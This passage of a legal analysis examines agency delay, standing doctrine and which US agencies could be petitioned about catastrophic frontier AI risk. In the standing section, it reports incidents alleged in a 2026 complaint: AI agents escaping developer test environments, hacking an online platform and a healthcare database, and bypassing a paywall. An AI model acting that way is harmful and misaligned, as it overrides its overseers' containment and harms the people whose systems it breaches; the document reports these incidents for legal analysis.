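Bybee's warning proved accurate. EPA revoked every tolerance, and farm groups and a manufacturer sued. In *RRVSG Assoc. v. Michael Regan* (2023), the Eighth Circuit found that EPA had acted as if it had no discretion and had ruled out changing the tolerances without properly considering it. EPA itself had identified 11 crops whose tolerances it might keep. In an update, EPA reported that those crops accounted for about 55% of the chlorpyrifos used in farming and confirmed that farmers could again use the insecticide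 on all the crops where it had been banned.

EPA still described the 2007 petition as "pending" in *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocation* (2024), its proposal to keep the 11 uses. It reopened public comments in February 2025. In July 2026, almost 19 years after the petition, Representative Michelle Fischbach pressed EPA for wider access to the pesticide in a *Letter to EPA Administrator Zeldin on Chlorpyrifos*.

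The Ninth Circuit was probably too patient before 2017 and too hasty in 2021. If it had enforced the February 2014 date, EPA would have had to answer while it was actively reviewing the evidence and several years before the presidency changed hands. California moved faster than the courts or EPA, announcing in October 2019 that sales there would end by February 2020.

### When an agency may say "not now"

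Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in *The Law of "Not Now"* (2014) that, unless Congress has indicated otherwise, an agency may lawfully postpone a decision because it thinks the subject doesn't need prompt attention. An agency can't do everything at once, so it has to decide which of its tasks matter most. But it may not ignore a statutory deadline, delay unreasonably, or use postponement to evade the statute or abandon its basic responsibilities.

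This argument fits EPA's refusal to regulate coal mines in *WildEarth* well, but it doesn't fit the agency's 2017 chlorpyrifos decision, because the statute barred EPA from keeping the tolerances while it put off the question of safety. EWG, an environmental health group, raised a similar objection in its *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2026). It told the D.C. Circuit in April that EPA had delayed action on the group's petition to the agency for seven years by deferring to the same kind of routine review.

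Sunstein and Vermeule's argument is more convincing when the agency explains why it is waiting. An agency that doesn't reply may have weighed the petition against its other work or may have forgotten it, and a court can't tell which. If the agency wrote back "not now," the biologists could at least challenge its priorities. That answer might also be sensible if the agency expected better tests for dangerous capabilities within a year. If it gave the same reason several years in a row, a court should be more skeptical, but no fixed number of postponements makes the next one unlawful.

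### How delay compares with the pace of AI releases

In 2026 the leading AI developers have released new frontier models every few months. A developer releasing one every four months would release four during the 18 months in the biologists' example, and 28 during the nine and a half years that EPA took to deny the chlorpyrifos petition.

Chlorpyrifos also stayed the same chemical, so researchers could keep adding to the evidence from 2007. The biologists' tests, however, might cover models that nobody uses by the time the agency reads the results, and the agency could refuse the petition for that reason. If the biologists kept sending new results, the agency could argue it needed more time to study them. The SEC made a similar argument against Coinbase, which had added to its petition a month before the SEC replied to the court. The biologists could reduce this problem by asking for a rule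 that covers every new frontier model and by relying on evidence that the danger persists from one model to the next.

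## Who has standing to sue over a risk that has not yet happened?

The biologists waiting for the agency to answer their petition about AI and biological weapons would have to show standing before a court considered the delay. That could be harder than proving the agency was slow, because the petition concerns an attack that has not happened, and nobody can say who would be hurt if it did.

### The test and its exception for procedural rights

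Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies". In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court set out the modern test. A challenger must have a concrete injury of their own that is actual or imminent, the injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant, and a favorable ruling must be likely to redress it.

*Lujan* concerned a rule that excused federal agencies from checking whether projects they funded abroad would harm endangered species. Two members of an environmental group had traveled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see crocodiles, elephants and leopards, and said they hoped to go back. They had no tickets or dates, so the Court held that their injury was not imminent. The Endangered Species Act let "any person" sue, but the Court held that plaintiffs still had to show an injury.

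Footnote 7 of the opinion relaxes the test for people with a procedural right. In the Court's example, someone who lives next to the site of a proposed dam can sue if the government skips a required environmental study, even though the study might not stop the dam and construction might take years. Someone on the other side of the country cannot sue, because the dam does not threaten anything of theirs.

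The biologists have a procedural right too, since section 553(e) of the APA lets them petition and section 555(b) entitles them to an answer. If footnote 7 applies, they would not have to prove that the agency would adopt their rule. They would still need to show that a concrete interest of their own is at risk, like that of the person living next to the proposed dam in the footnote's example.

### How Massachusetts qualified

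In the greenhouse gas case, the U.S. Supreme Court (2007) needed only one petitioner with standing, and it chose Massachusetts. According to affidavits that EPA did not contest, warming had raised global sea levels by 10 to 20 centimeters during the 20th century, and Massachusetts was already losing coastal land to the rising sea. The state owned much of that land. Justice Stevens wrote that the state's loss was concrete even though others had suffered similar losses.

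EPA argued that new American cars contributed so little to warming that its refusal to regulate their emissions did not matter. Stevens answered that US transportation had emitted more than 1.7 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6% of the world total. He reasoned that limiting car emissions would slow warming somewhat, whatever China and India did. He concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real", and that the rule the petitioners sought would reduce it to some extent.

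Massachusetts had two further advantages. The Clean Air Act gave it a right to challenge EPA's refusal in court, which Stevens treated as a procedural right under footnote 7. It was also a state, and Stevens said states deserve "special solicitude" when courts decide standing. By joining the Union, Massachusetts had given up the power to force Rhode Island to cut emissions or to negotiate a treaty with India, and federal law might override the state's own limits on car emissions. Congress had told EPA to protect the state instead. Stevens cited a 1907 case in which Georgia sued Tennessee copper companies whose fumes were destroying its forests and crops.

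Stevens did not say how much difference special solicitude made. Watts and Wildermuth (2007), in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, tried to clarify it by separating three kinds of state interest. The first is proprietary interests, such as land, which they thought courts should treat like a private owner's. The others are quasi-sovereign interests in residents' well-being and sovereign interests in making and enforcing the state's own laws. They read the opinion as still requiring a state that sues over a quasi-sovereign interest to show an injury to itself or its residents, which would make special solicitude less helpful than the phrase suggests.

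### Roberts's dissent

Chief Justice John Roberts, in his Massachusetts v. EPA dissent, which FindLaw reproduces, found no basis for giving states special solicitude on standing. He argued that the Clean Air Act provision gave states no more rights than anyone else, and that in the 1907 case, Georgia v. Tennessee Copper, nobody had doubted Georgia's injury and the dispute was only over its remedy. He also pointed out that the majority invoked Massachusetts's sovereign interests but then relied on its injury as a landowner.

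Roberts then examined the evidence about the land. One expert predicted that the sea would rise 20 to 70 centimeters by 2100. Another used a computer model to predict which state land would flood, but the model's elevations were off by about 30 centimeters on average and by as much as 70. Roberts thought that accepting such estimates over a century made the imminence requirement "utterly toothless".

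He had similar doubts about cause and remedy. New American cars produced less than 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and 80% of emissions came from outside the United States. The majority had shown that a rule would reduce emissions but, in his view, not that the reduction would probably save any of the coast.

Stevens has the better argument about small contributions. If a source of 6% of the world's carbon dioxide were too minor to sue over, nobody could challenge a refusal to regulate any part of a problem with many causes. Roberts is more persuasive when he criticizes the evidence, and the majority avoided much of that criticism because EPA had not disputed the affidavits. An agency defending a refusal today would almost certainly dispute such affidavits.

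### The cases since 2007

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government monitor foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They thought the government would intercept their calls with foreign clients and sources, and some had started flying overseas to talk in person. The Supreme Court ruled 5-4 that they lacked standing. It said a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. In a footnote, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, and in 2014 the justices unanimously said that either could be enough.

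In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana challenged immigration guidelines that prioritized arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent border crossers. The states said the guidelines would force them to spend more on prisons and public services. Eight justices agreed that the states could not sue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts have not traditionally let one party demand the arrest or prosecution of another. He added that federal policies often affect state budgets indirectly, and that such effects are a weaker basis for standing.

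Kavanaugh distinguished *Massachusetts* in a footnote because that case involved the denial of a petition that a statute authorized, not a choice about enforcement. A state worried about AI would therefore do better to petition for a rule than to complain that the FTC had not sued a developer, since that complaint would have to overcome both *Texas* and the *Chaney* presumption. Special solicitude may not help the state much in either case. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices, suggested that lower courts should not rely on the idea.

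A week later, the Court allowed Missouri to challenge student loan cancellation because a loan servicer the state had created would lose about $44 million a year in fees. That loss followed directly from the policy, whereas the costs in *Texas* depended on what the people who avoided arrest later did.

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who oppose abortion challenged FDA decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. They did not prescribe it, but they expected to treat women with complications from it. All nine justices held that the doctors lacked standing. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that if doctors could sue over any policy that might send them more patients, firefighters could sue over weaker building codes. The firefighters in the battery example therefore have a weaker case for standing than the invented judge assumed. Their best argument would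 rest on members already injured in battery fires rather than on the extra work the fires create.

The medical associations in that case had also spent time and money on studies and on petitions to the FDA. The Court said that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning. The biologists therefore could not claim the time and money they spent writing their own petition as an injury.

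In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), by contrast, the Court held by seven votes to two that companies that make gasoline and ethanol had standing. They had sued over lost sales after EPA let California require carmakers to sell more electric vehicles. California and EPA argued that striking down the rules might change nothing, because customers now wanted electric cars anyway. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that, as a matter of common sense, carmakers would probably sell more fuel-burning cars without the rules, and that even a small increase in fuel sales would be enough for standing.

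Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the Court seemed more welcoming to businesses than to other challengers. The cases can be reconciled because the fuel companies were the evident target of a rule meant to reduce fuel use, while the doctors' injury depended on several uncertain steps. But their effect favors people who want less regulation, because a rule usually costs identifiable people or businesses money immediately, while the lack of a rule often puts many people at a small risk later.

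### When many people each face a small risk

The D.C. Circuit has addressed this problem more directly than the Supreme Court. Methyl bromide is a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, and an international treaty phased it out except for critical uses. In 2004 EPA issued a rule allowing some of those uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) argued that EPA had allowed too much, which would expose its members to more ultraviolet light and cause more skin cancer among them.

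Randolph, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, first held that NRDC lacked standing, and the court dismissed the case. Both sides then filed further arguments, and the D.C. Circuit (2006) reconsidered. The new opinion put the lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000 per person. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule, and held that NRDC had standing. According to FindLaw's *Natural Res. Def. Council v. Environmental Prot. Agency* (2006), NRDC still lost on the merits because it relied on later agreements under the treaty that were not binding law.

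With 500,000 members, the arithmetic is:

500,000 × 1/200,000 = 2.5 expected cases

If the members' risks are independent, the chance that none of them gets cancer from the rule is about e^−2.5, or 8%. So there is roughly a 92% chance that the rule causes cancer in at least one member, although nobody can say which one.

Now suppose the same 500,000 people face an illustrative 1% chance of a single AI catastrophe that would harm all of them.

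| | Skin cancer | One catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each member | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected number harmed | 2.5 | 5,000 |
| Chance that at least one member is harmed | About 92% | 1% |

The catastrophe is 2,000 times worse than the cancer by the first two measures. But there is a 99% chance that it harms none of the members, because they would be harmed together or not at all. A judge who asks whether an injury is "certainly impending" could therefore find that the cancer meets that test but the catastrophe does not.

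*Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) weakens that reasoning. Environmental groups had challenged rules that limited public comment on some Forest Service projects. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the Sierra Club had more than 700,000 members, so some of them would surely visit the affected forests. The majority rejected this use of statistics and required the groups to identify a member who would be harmed. If NRDC can't rely on some unidentified member getting cancer, its standing has to rest on the risk that each named member already faces, and a member facing a 1 in 100 risk should then have a much stronger claim than one facing 1 in 200,000.

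The better reason for treating skin cancer risk and AI risk differently is the quality of the evidence. Scientists can estimate skin cancer risk from data on ultraviolet exposure and past cases. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a figure like 1%, and experts' estimates vary widely. A court could not easily tell a careful estimate from a guess, and if it accepted any figure an expert offered, almost anyone could sue over almost any risk.

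A challenger would also need to know how much of the risk comes from the agency's refusal. Suppose the rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.8%. The refusal then adds 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500 for each person. That is still 400 times the risk in the methyl bromide case, but the challenger would have to defend both the 1% and the 0.8% estimates.

The D.C. Circuit became stricter the next year. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, argued that a federal standard for tire-pressure warnings was too weak and would lead to more crashes. The D.C. Circuit (2007) asked for more evidence before deciding whether the group had standing. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that a challenger would need to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after taking that increase into account. In 2008 the court found the group's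 statistics inadequate and dismissed the case.

A 1% chance may fail the second condition, however terrible the outcome. *Clapper* made standing harder to establish, though it did not overrule the methyl bromide decision. Breyer's *Clapper* dissent, quoted on Go Syfert's *Nat Resrc Def Cncl v. EPA* page, cited that decision as a case in which an increased lifetime risk of cancer was enough for standing. The majority did not address that decision.

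### Who could sue over frontier AI?

Suppose a federal agency with authority over AI models refuses a petition for a safety rule. A citizen who fears a catastrophe would be the weakest challenger. They might quote the developers' own executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has put the risk of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. That shows the fear is not eccentric, but it does not show how much the missing rule adds to the risk. The biologists would be in much the same position, because knowing more about the danger does not make them more likely to be its victims.

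In September 2026, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* considered whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster, and its headline gave the attorneys' answer as "Not So Fast". *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post by a non-lawyer, is somewhat more hopeful. It suggests that US courts dislike speculating about what might kill people but could be persuaded if they saw AI as similar to known dangers, such as a badly built bridge. That argument concerns suits against developers for nuisance or reckless endangerment, and it would not by itself give anyone standing against an agency.

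People have already sued developers over AI risk in general terms. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a Hawaii resident's federal suit to keep the company's products out of the state on safety grounds. In another case, over the collection of personal data, the plaintiffs warned at length about threats to civilization. Microsoft replied that they had not identified any harm "they individually suffered", according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft says AI data privacy lawsuit 'devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole'*. An agency's lawyers would make the same argument against the citizen.

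A hospital or an electric utility already paying to defend itself against hacking by AI would have a much better case. If a hospital spends an extra $2 million a year on security because AI agents keep probing its network, that money is a present, concrete loss. The agency would cite *Clapper* and call the spending self-inflicted. The hospital could respond with *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), in which farmers had standing because they would have to test their alfalfa for genes from a neighbor's modified crop, a reasonable precaution against a substantial risk.

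Recent incidents would also help the hospital show that its risk is substantial. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments in July 2026 and hacked an online platform, and another agent that got into an Australian government healthcare database.

The hospital would struggle most to connect its costs to the missing rule. If most of the attacks came from criminals using foreign models that the agency could not regulate, a US rule might save the hospital nothing. It would need logs or expert evidence showing that a meaningful share of the attacks depended on models the rule would cover. *Diamond* suggests that the hospital would only have to prove that the rule would likely save it money, even if the amount were small.

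A state could bring the same kind of claim for its own computers. The complaint lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and an agent that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. Because these incidents involve the states' own systems, they are closer to Massachusetts's loss of coastline than a general fear for residents' safety would be. But one past incident is not enough to support a suit about future regulation, so the state would have to show that more were likely. It should also document what it spent on investigation and repairs, as Missouri documented its servicer's fees.

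A state that sued only on behalf of its residents would probably fail. The Supreme Court has long held that the federal government, not the state, represents citizens in their relations with that government, and it repeated in 2024 that states cannot sue the federal government as their citizens' representative. A state has a stronger sovereign interest if a federal agency tries to override its AI law. Watts and Wildermuth argued that a state should then be able to sue without meeting the *Lujan* test, though the Court has not gone that far. Such a suit would challenge federal action, however, and would not make an agency explain why it had done nothing.

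The last possible challenger is a group that has been denied information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat a pro-Israel lobbying organization as a political committee, which would have required the organization to disclose its donors and spending. The Supreme Court held that the voters were injured because they could not get information that, on their reading, the law required the organization to publish. The Court considered this harm concrete even though millions of other voters lacked the same information.

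*Akins* also helps plaintiffs show redress. The justices held that they had standing even though the Commission might reach the same result again for a different and lawful reason, as in *Chenery*. If a federal statute required AI developers to publish their safety test results and the responsible agency wrongly excused one of them, a group that wanted to use the results could show an injury without predicting a disaster or proving that the model was dangerous.

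A group that wants to know what a model can do would need a statute that gives the public a right to that information. After a 2021 Supreme Court decision on credit reports, the group should also explain how the missing information affects it. A researcher who compares safety tests, or a hospital deciding which model to install, could do that easily. Anyone can sue under the Freedom of Information Act when an agency wrongly withholds records, but that law covers only existing documents and does not require the agency to justify a refusal to regulate.

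### The nonprofits' suit against the developers

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. By filing in a California state court, the four nonprofit groups avoided the federal standing rules.

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. They also argue that the companies are creating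 a public nuisance.

*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes a lawsuit that seeks a court order rather than damages. The order would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the filing, and would stop AI systems from running research to build more capable AI. Hetzscholdt thinks the 63-page complaint presents good evidence of safety problems but a weaker case for such a sweeping order.

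Article III does not apply in state courts, but the Unfair Competition Law has its own test for standing. Since a 2004 ballot measure, a private plaintiff must have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The incidents at the start of the complaint happened to other people, and the risk of extinction would not satisfy the test because nobody has yet lost money or property from it. The groups' most promising theory is that they had to divert staff and money to respond to the companies' conduct. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association, which had spent staff time responding to an insurer's referral policy.

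The US Supreme Court rejected a similar theory in the mifepristone case a year later, so the choice of court could decide whether the groups get a hearing. Moving the case to federal court might not help the developers, because a federal judge who found no Article III standing would normally have to send it back to state court. Public Citizen could not get a federal court to hear its complaint about tires, but it may do better here. It would still have to prove that the companies broke the law, and winning would not require any regulator to explain itself.

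State attorneys general can sue more easily. Watts and Wildermuth note that a government enforcing its own laws in its own courts does not have to show the kind of injury that *Lujan* requires. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued the company in October. An OpenAI spokesperson said that after Florida's request the company had paused training its most capable models until it added safeguards. The judge had not yet ruled.

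## Which federal bodies could be petitioned about frontier AI, and what would a court do?

Public Citizen, one of the four groups suing AI developers in California, also petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 2023 for a rule on deceptive AI in campaign advertisements, and the FEC refused. The commission's notice and its chairman's separate statement are probably the fullest explanation federal officials have given for declining to make an AI rule.

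A petition about the dangers of frontier models would have to go elsewhere. The best candidate is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although a court would probably uphold a carefully written refusal.

### The FEC's refusal on campaign deepfakes

Federal campaign law bars candidates and their agents from pretending to speak, write or act for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. It also bars anyone from pretending to represent a candidate or party to raise money. On July 13, 2023, Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to clarify in its regulations that the first ban covers deliberately false AI-generated content, such as a fake video of an opponent, unless the use of AI is clearly disclosed.

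The FEC invited public comments and received more than 2,000. On September 19, 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, it voted not to start a rulemaking. It explained in *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) that the ban was "technology neutral" and already covered the same fraud committed with AI, so it would apply the ban to particular technologies case by case.

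The commission also adopted an interpretive rule, a statement of what an agency thinks existing law means. According to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), the rule lists AI-assisted media alongside forged signatures and altered documents as possible means of committing the fraud. This gave Public Citizen part of the clarification it had asked for, without a new regulation.

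The FEC's chairman, Sean Cooksey, went much further in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, arguing that the commission had no power over most campaign deepfakes. In his view, the law forbids a campaign from posing as its opponent but not from lying about what the opponent said, so an ad that correctly named its sponsor would generally be legal even if it invented the opponent's words. Several bills in Congress would have given the FEC wider power, which he took as evidence that the commission didn't already have that power.

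Cooksey added that the FEC lacked technical expertise, had seen few campaigns use AI and had never handled an enforcement case about it. He also thought a ban would probably violate the First Amendment. He considered each of his main reasons enough to reject the petition.

A court would probably have upheld the FEC's refusal, even though the commission did not resolve Public Citizen's question of whether a fake video of an opponent counts as speaking for that opponent. The commission replied that the ban covers every technology. Cooksey addressed the question, but he was writing for himself, and under the Chenery principle a court could not use his reasons to fill the gap in the commission's explanation.

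The gap might not have mattered. Courts let agencies choose between making rules and deciding cases one at a time, as the Third Circuit did even while ruling for Coinbase. Campaign law also didn't require the FEC to make this rule. The FEC's explanation was about as thin as the one for the egg-label refusal that the Ninth Circuit upheld. If a court had sent the petition back, the FEC could have denied it again by adopting a few paragraphs of Cooksey's statement.

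In that second round, a judge might have had to decide whether Cooksey was right about the FEC's authority. Past FEC decisions and a few court rulings supported him. But Public Citizen had a reasonable reply, because a fake recording of a candidate's voice does purport to be that candidate speaking.

### Where a petition about frontier AI could go

| Body | What it can do about frontier models | Does the APA right to petition apply? |
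|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Require licenses for exports | Not to its export-control work |
| The President | Direct agencies to use powers they already have | No |
| White House cyber and science offices | Help run a voluntary review of new models | Possibly, but they have no clear power to bind developers |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also in Commerce | Test models and write voluntary guidance | Yes, for guidance |
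| FTC | Make rules against unfair or deceptive business practices | Yes |

### The office that switched off two models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the strongest power over frontier AI of any body in the table. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Rozenshtein identified the order to Anthropic as the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

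Someone who wants the government to restrict a dangerous model has no APA right to petition BIS for an export rule. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, exempts export-control functions from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of the APA. Anyone can still write to BIS, but the APA doesn't require it to answer, and a court can't use the APA to review a refusal or a delay.

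The exemption does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), so a person who can't make BIS explain itself can still request its records.

A challenger can also still sue by claiming that officials violated the Constitution or acted "ultra vires", meaning beyond the powers Congress gave them. The Supreme Court said in a 2025 nuclear-waste case that ultra vires claims rarely succeed, because the challenger generally has to show that the agency did something a statute specifically prohibits. *Out of Control*, a law journal article about export rules, calls the available challenges "relative long shots".

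Legion LegalTech, a small company that builds software for litigators, brought such a suit on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the June order. Its founder had discovered during development work that Fable 5 had stopped working. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company accused the government of exceeding its authority under both the export-control statute and a statute on economic emergencies.

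Legion had a serious argument that giving users access to a model is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers.

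The government withdrew the order on June 30, and Legion dropped the case before a judge resolved the dispute. Legion's founder later swore in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Rothrock, 2026) that the government never disclosed its criteria for suspending or restoring the models.

An ultra vires claim works best where Congress has set a clear limit. A Lawfare article gives a better example than Legion's, from a dispute over licenses to sell advanced chips to China. The export statute forbids any fee for processing a license application, yet the government demanded a share of the sales. The article suggests that American customers whose chip orders suffered, and possibly some states, could sue.

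All these suits help people whom an export control has hurt or who object to the terms of a license. They would do little for someone who wants BIS to restrict another model. The export statute leaves officials to decide which technologies need controls and which controls are appropriate, so a challenger could hardly show that leaving a particular model unrestricted violated a specific command.

### The unpublished White House framework

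Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, which directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under this framework, as Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes it, a developer would let the government determine whether a new model is a "covered frontier model" and, if so, examine it for up to 30 days before anyone else got access. Selected "trusted partners" could then use the model before its general release.

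The White House announced in August that the framework was finished but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes the executive order for relying on broad discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

A petition to the President for stricter reviews would create no legal duty to reply. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts sued after losing a House seat because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas. The Supreme Court held that the APA doesn't cover the President, since Congress hadn't clearly included the office in the definition of an agency. It also held that the department's census report wasn't final agency action, because the President could still change the figures. The same reasoning would also help an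 office that only advises the President on AI.

The offices that work on the framework may count as agencies. Courts have treated some White House offices as agencies if they do more than advise the President, and Protect Democracy argues that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy both qualify. But a petitioner would have to find a statute that lets one of them regulate developers, and the government hasn't identified any statutory basis for the framework. The framework also isn't public, so it would be hard to propose amendments to it.

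Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed FOIA requests for the document on August 7 and sued the two White House offices, BIS and the Treasury Department on September 1. The government answered on October 30 that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

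The framework is seven pages long. The government withheld it partly under the FOIA exemption for national security, which protects only properly classified information. The government will need to explain that choice, because a White House official had defended the secrecy in August by telling reporters that the government needn't broadcast everything that is unclassified, which suggests the framework was unclassified. Most of the other records are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners may use a model early.

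The government identified only one record on the framework's legal authority, a draft executive order from May, and withheld it as privileged. No court had ruled on these claims by early November. If Protect Democracy wins, the documents might reveal a legal basis for a later petition.

### The center that tests models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with frontier developers to test their models, but it can't make binding rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepted this limit in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) and recommended using CAISI as a technical adviser until Congress creates a dedicated agency. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a bill that would instead give rulemaking power to a new Commerce Department official.

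A petition to CAISI could still be useful, because the right to petition extends to guidance. Engineers could, for example, ask it to publish a method for writing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A court could require CAISI to answer, but developers could ignore any guidance it published. Even so, a published method would make it harder for another agency to refuse a binding rule on the ground that nobody knows how to write a safety case.

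### What the FTC can do

The FTC can already make binding rules that reach most AI companies. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must find that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

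Under section 18, the FTC may write rules that define particular unfair or deceptive practices and set requirements to prevent them. Companies that knowingly break such a rule risk civil penalties. The procedure is slower than ordinary APA rulemaking. Before formally proposing a rule, the FTC must publish an advance notice, send it to congressional committees and have reason to believe the practice is "prevalent". It must then offer an informal hearing, with a chance to cross-examine witnesses on important disputed facts. Even its fairly uncontroversial rule against impersonating businesses and government offices took more than two years.

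The FTC posts a qualifying petition online, takes comments for 30 days, and then considers the merits. According to the Federal Register notice for one AI petition in January 2026, publication doesn't affect the petition's legal status, and the FTC may grant or deny it in whole or in part.

Andrew Gonzalez, a private citizen, had filed that petition the previous November. *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Deceptive Pricing Architecture and Algorithmic Market Manipulation* (Gonzalez, 2025) asked for a rule making companies disclose when they use AI to profile customers and manipulate prices. It drew only eight comments, but some came from established organizations. *Consumer and Law Student Groups Personalized Algorithmic Pricing Public Comment* (2026) supported Gonzalez and asked the FTC to treat the comment as a separate petition if necessary. This was a sensible precaution because it could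 give the groups a denial of their own to challenge.

On August 19 the FTC proposed a policy statement on personalized pricing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). Under the proposal, a company that hides its use of personal data to set prices would probably violate section 5. The FTC also acknowledged that it has no power to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances, according to PPC Land's *Retailers face FTC enforcement over undisclosed personalized pricing*.

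The FTC doesn't appear to have formally granted or denied the petition. Like the FEC in its interpretive rule, it responded to the problem by explaining how it reads existing law. A policy statement is much quicker to write than a section 18 rule, but it creates no new duty, so the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company had deceived people.

Earlier attempts to get the FTC to act on AI had mixed results. The Electronic Privacy Information Center petitioned in 2020 for a rule on the commercial use of AI. Two years later the FTC began a much broader inquiry into commercial surveillance, including automated decisions, but it never proposed a rule. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, another advocacy group, filed a complaint asking the FTC to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of its GPT models. Reporters learned that July that the FTC was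 investigating OpenAI, though it isn't clear that the complaint was the reason. If the FTC had ignored the complaint, courts would almost certainly have refused to hear a challenge because of the presumption against reviewing enforcement decisions.

The current FTC has been openly reluctant to make AI rules. Chris Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection bureau, said in January that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). A month earlier, the FTC had canceled a 2024 settlement with Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews. It cited the President's AI Action Plan as part of the reason, according to National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026).

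The FTC has been more willing to investigate. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The subpoenas reportedly covered safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

### A petition for published safety cases

Nobody appears to have petitioned a federal agency for a rule on catastrophic AI risk. In July 2026 about a thousand employees of AI companies called for regulation in an open letter (Washenko 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*), but no agency has to answer an open letter. In September ARI joined Public Citizen and other groups in asking Senate leaders for mandatory safety standards (ARI 2026). One recent petition about AI, *Petition for Rulemaking to Establish a Regulatory Pathway*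 (SEC 2026), asks for a way to register AI systems in the securities business.

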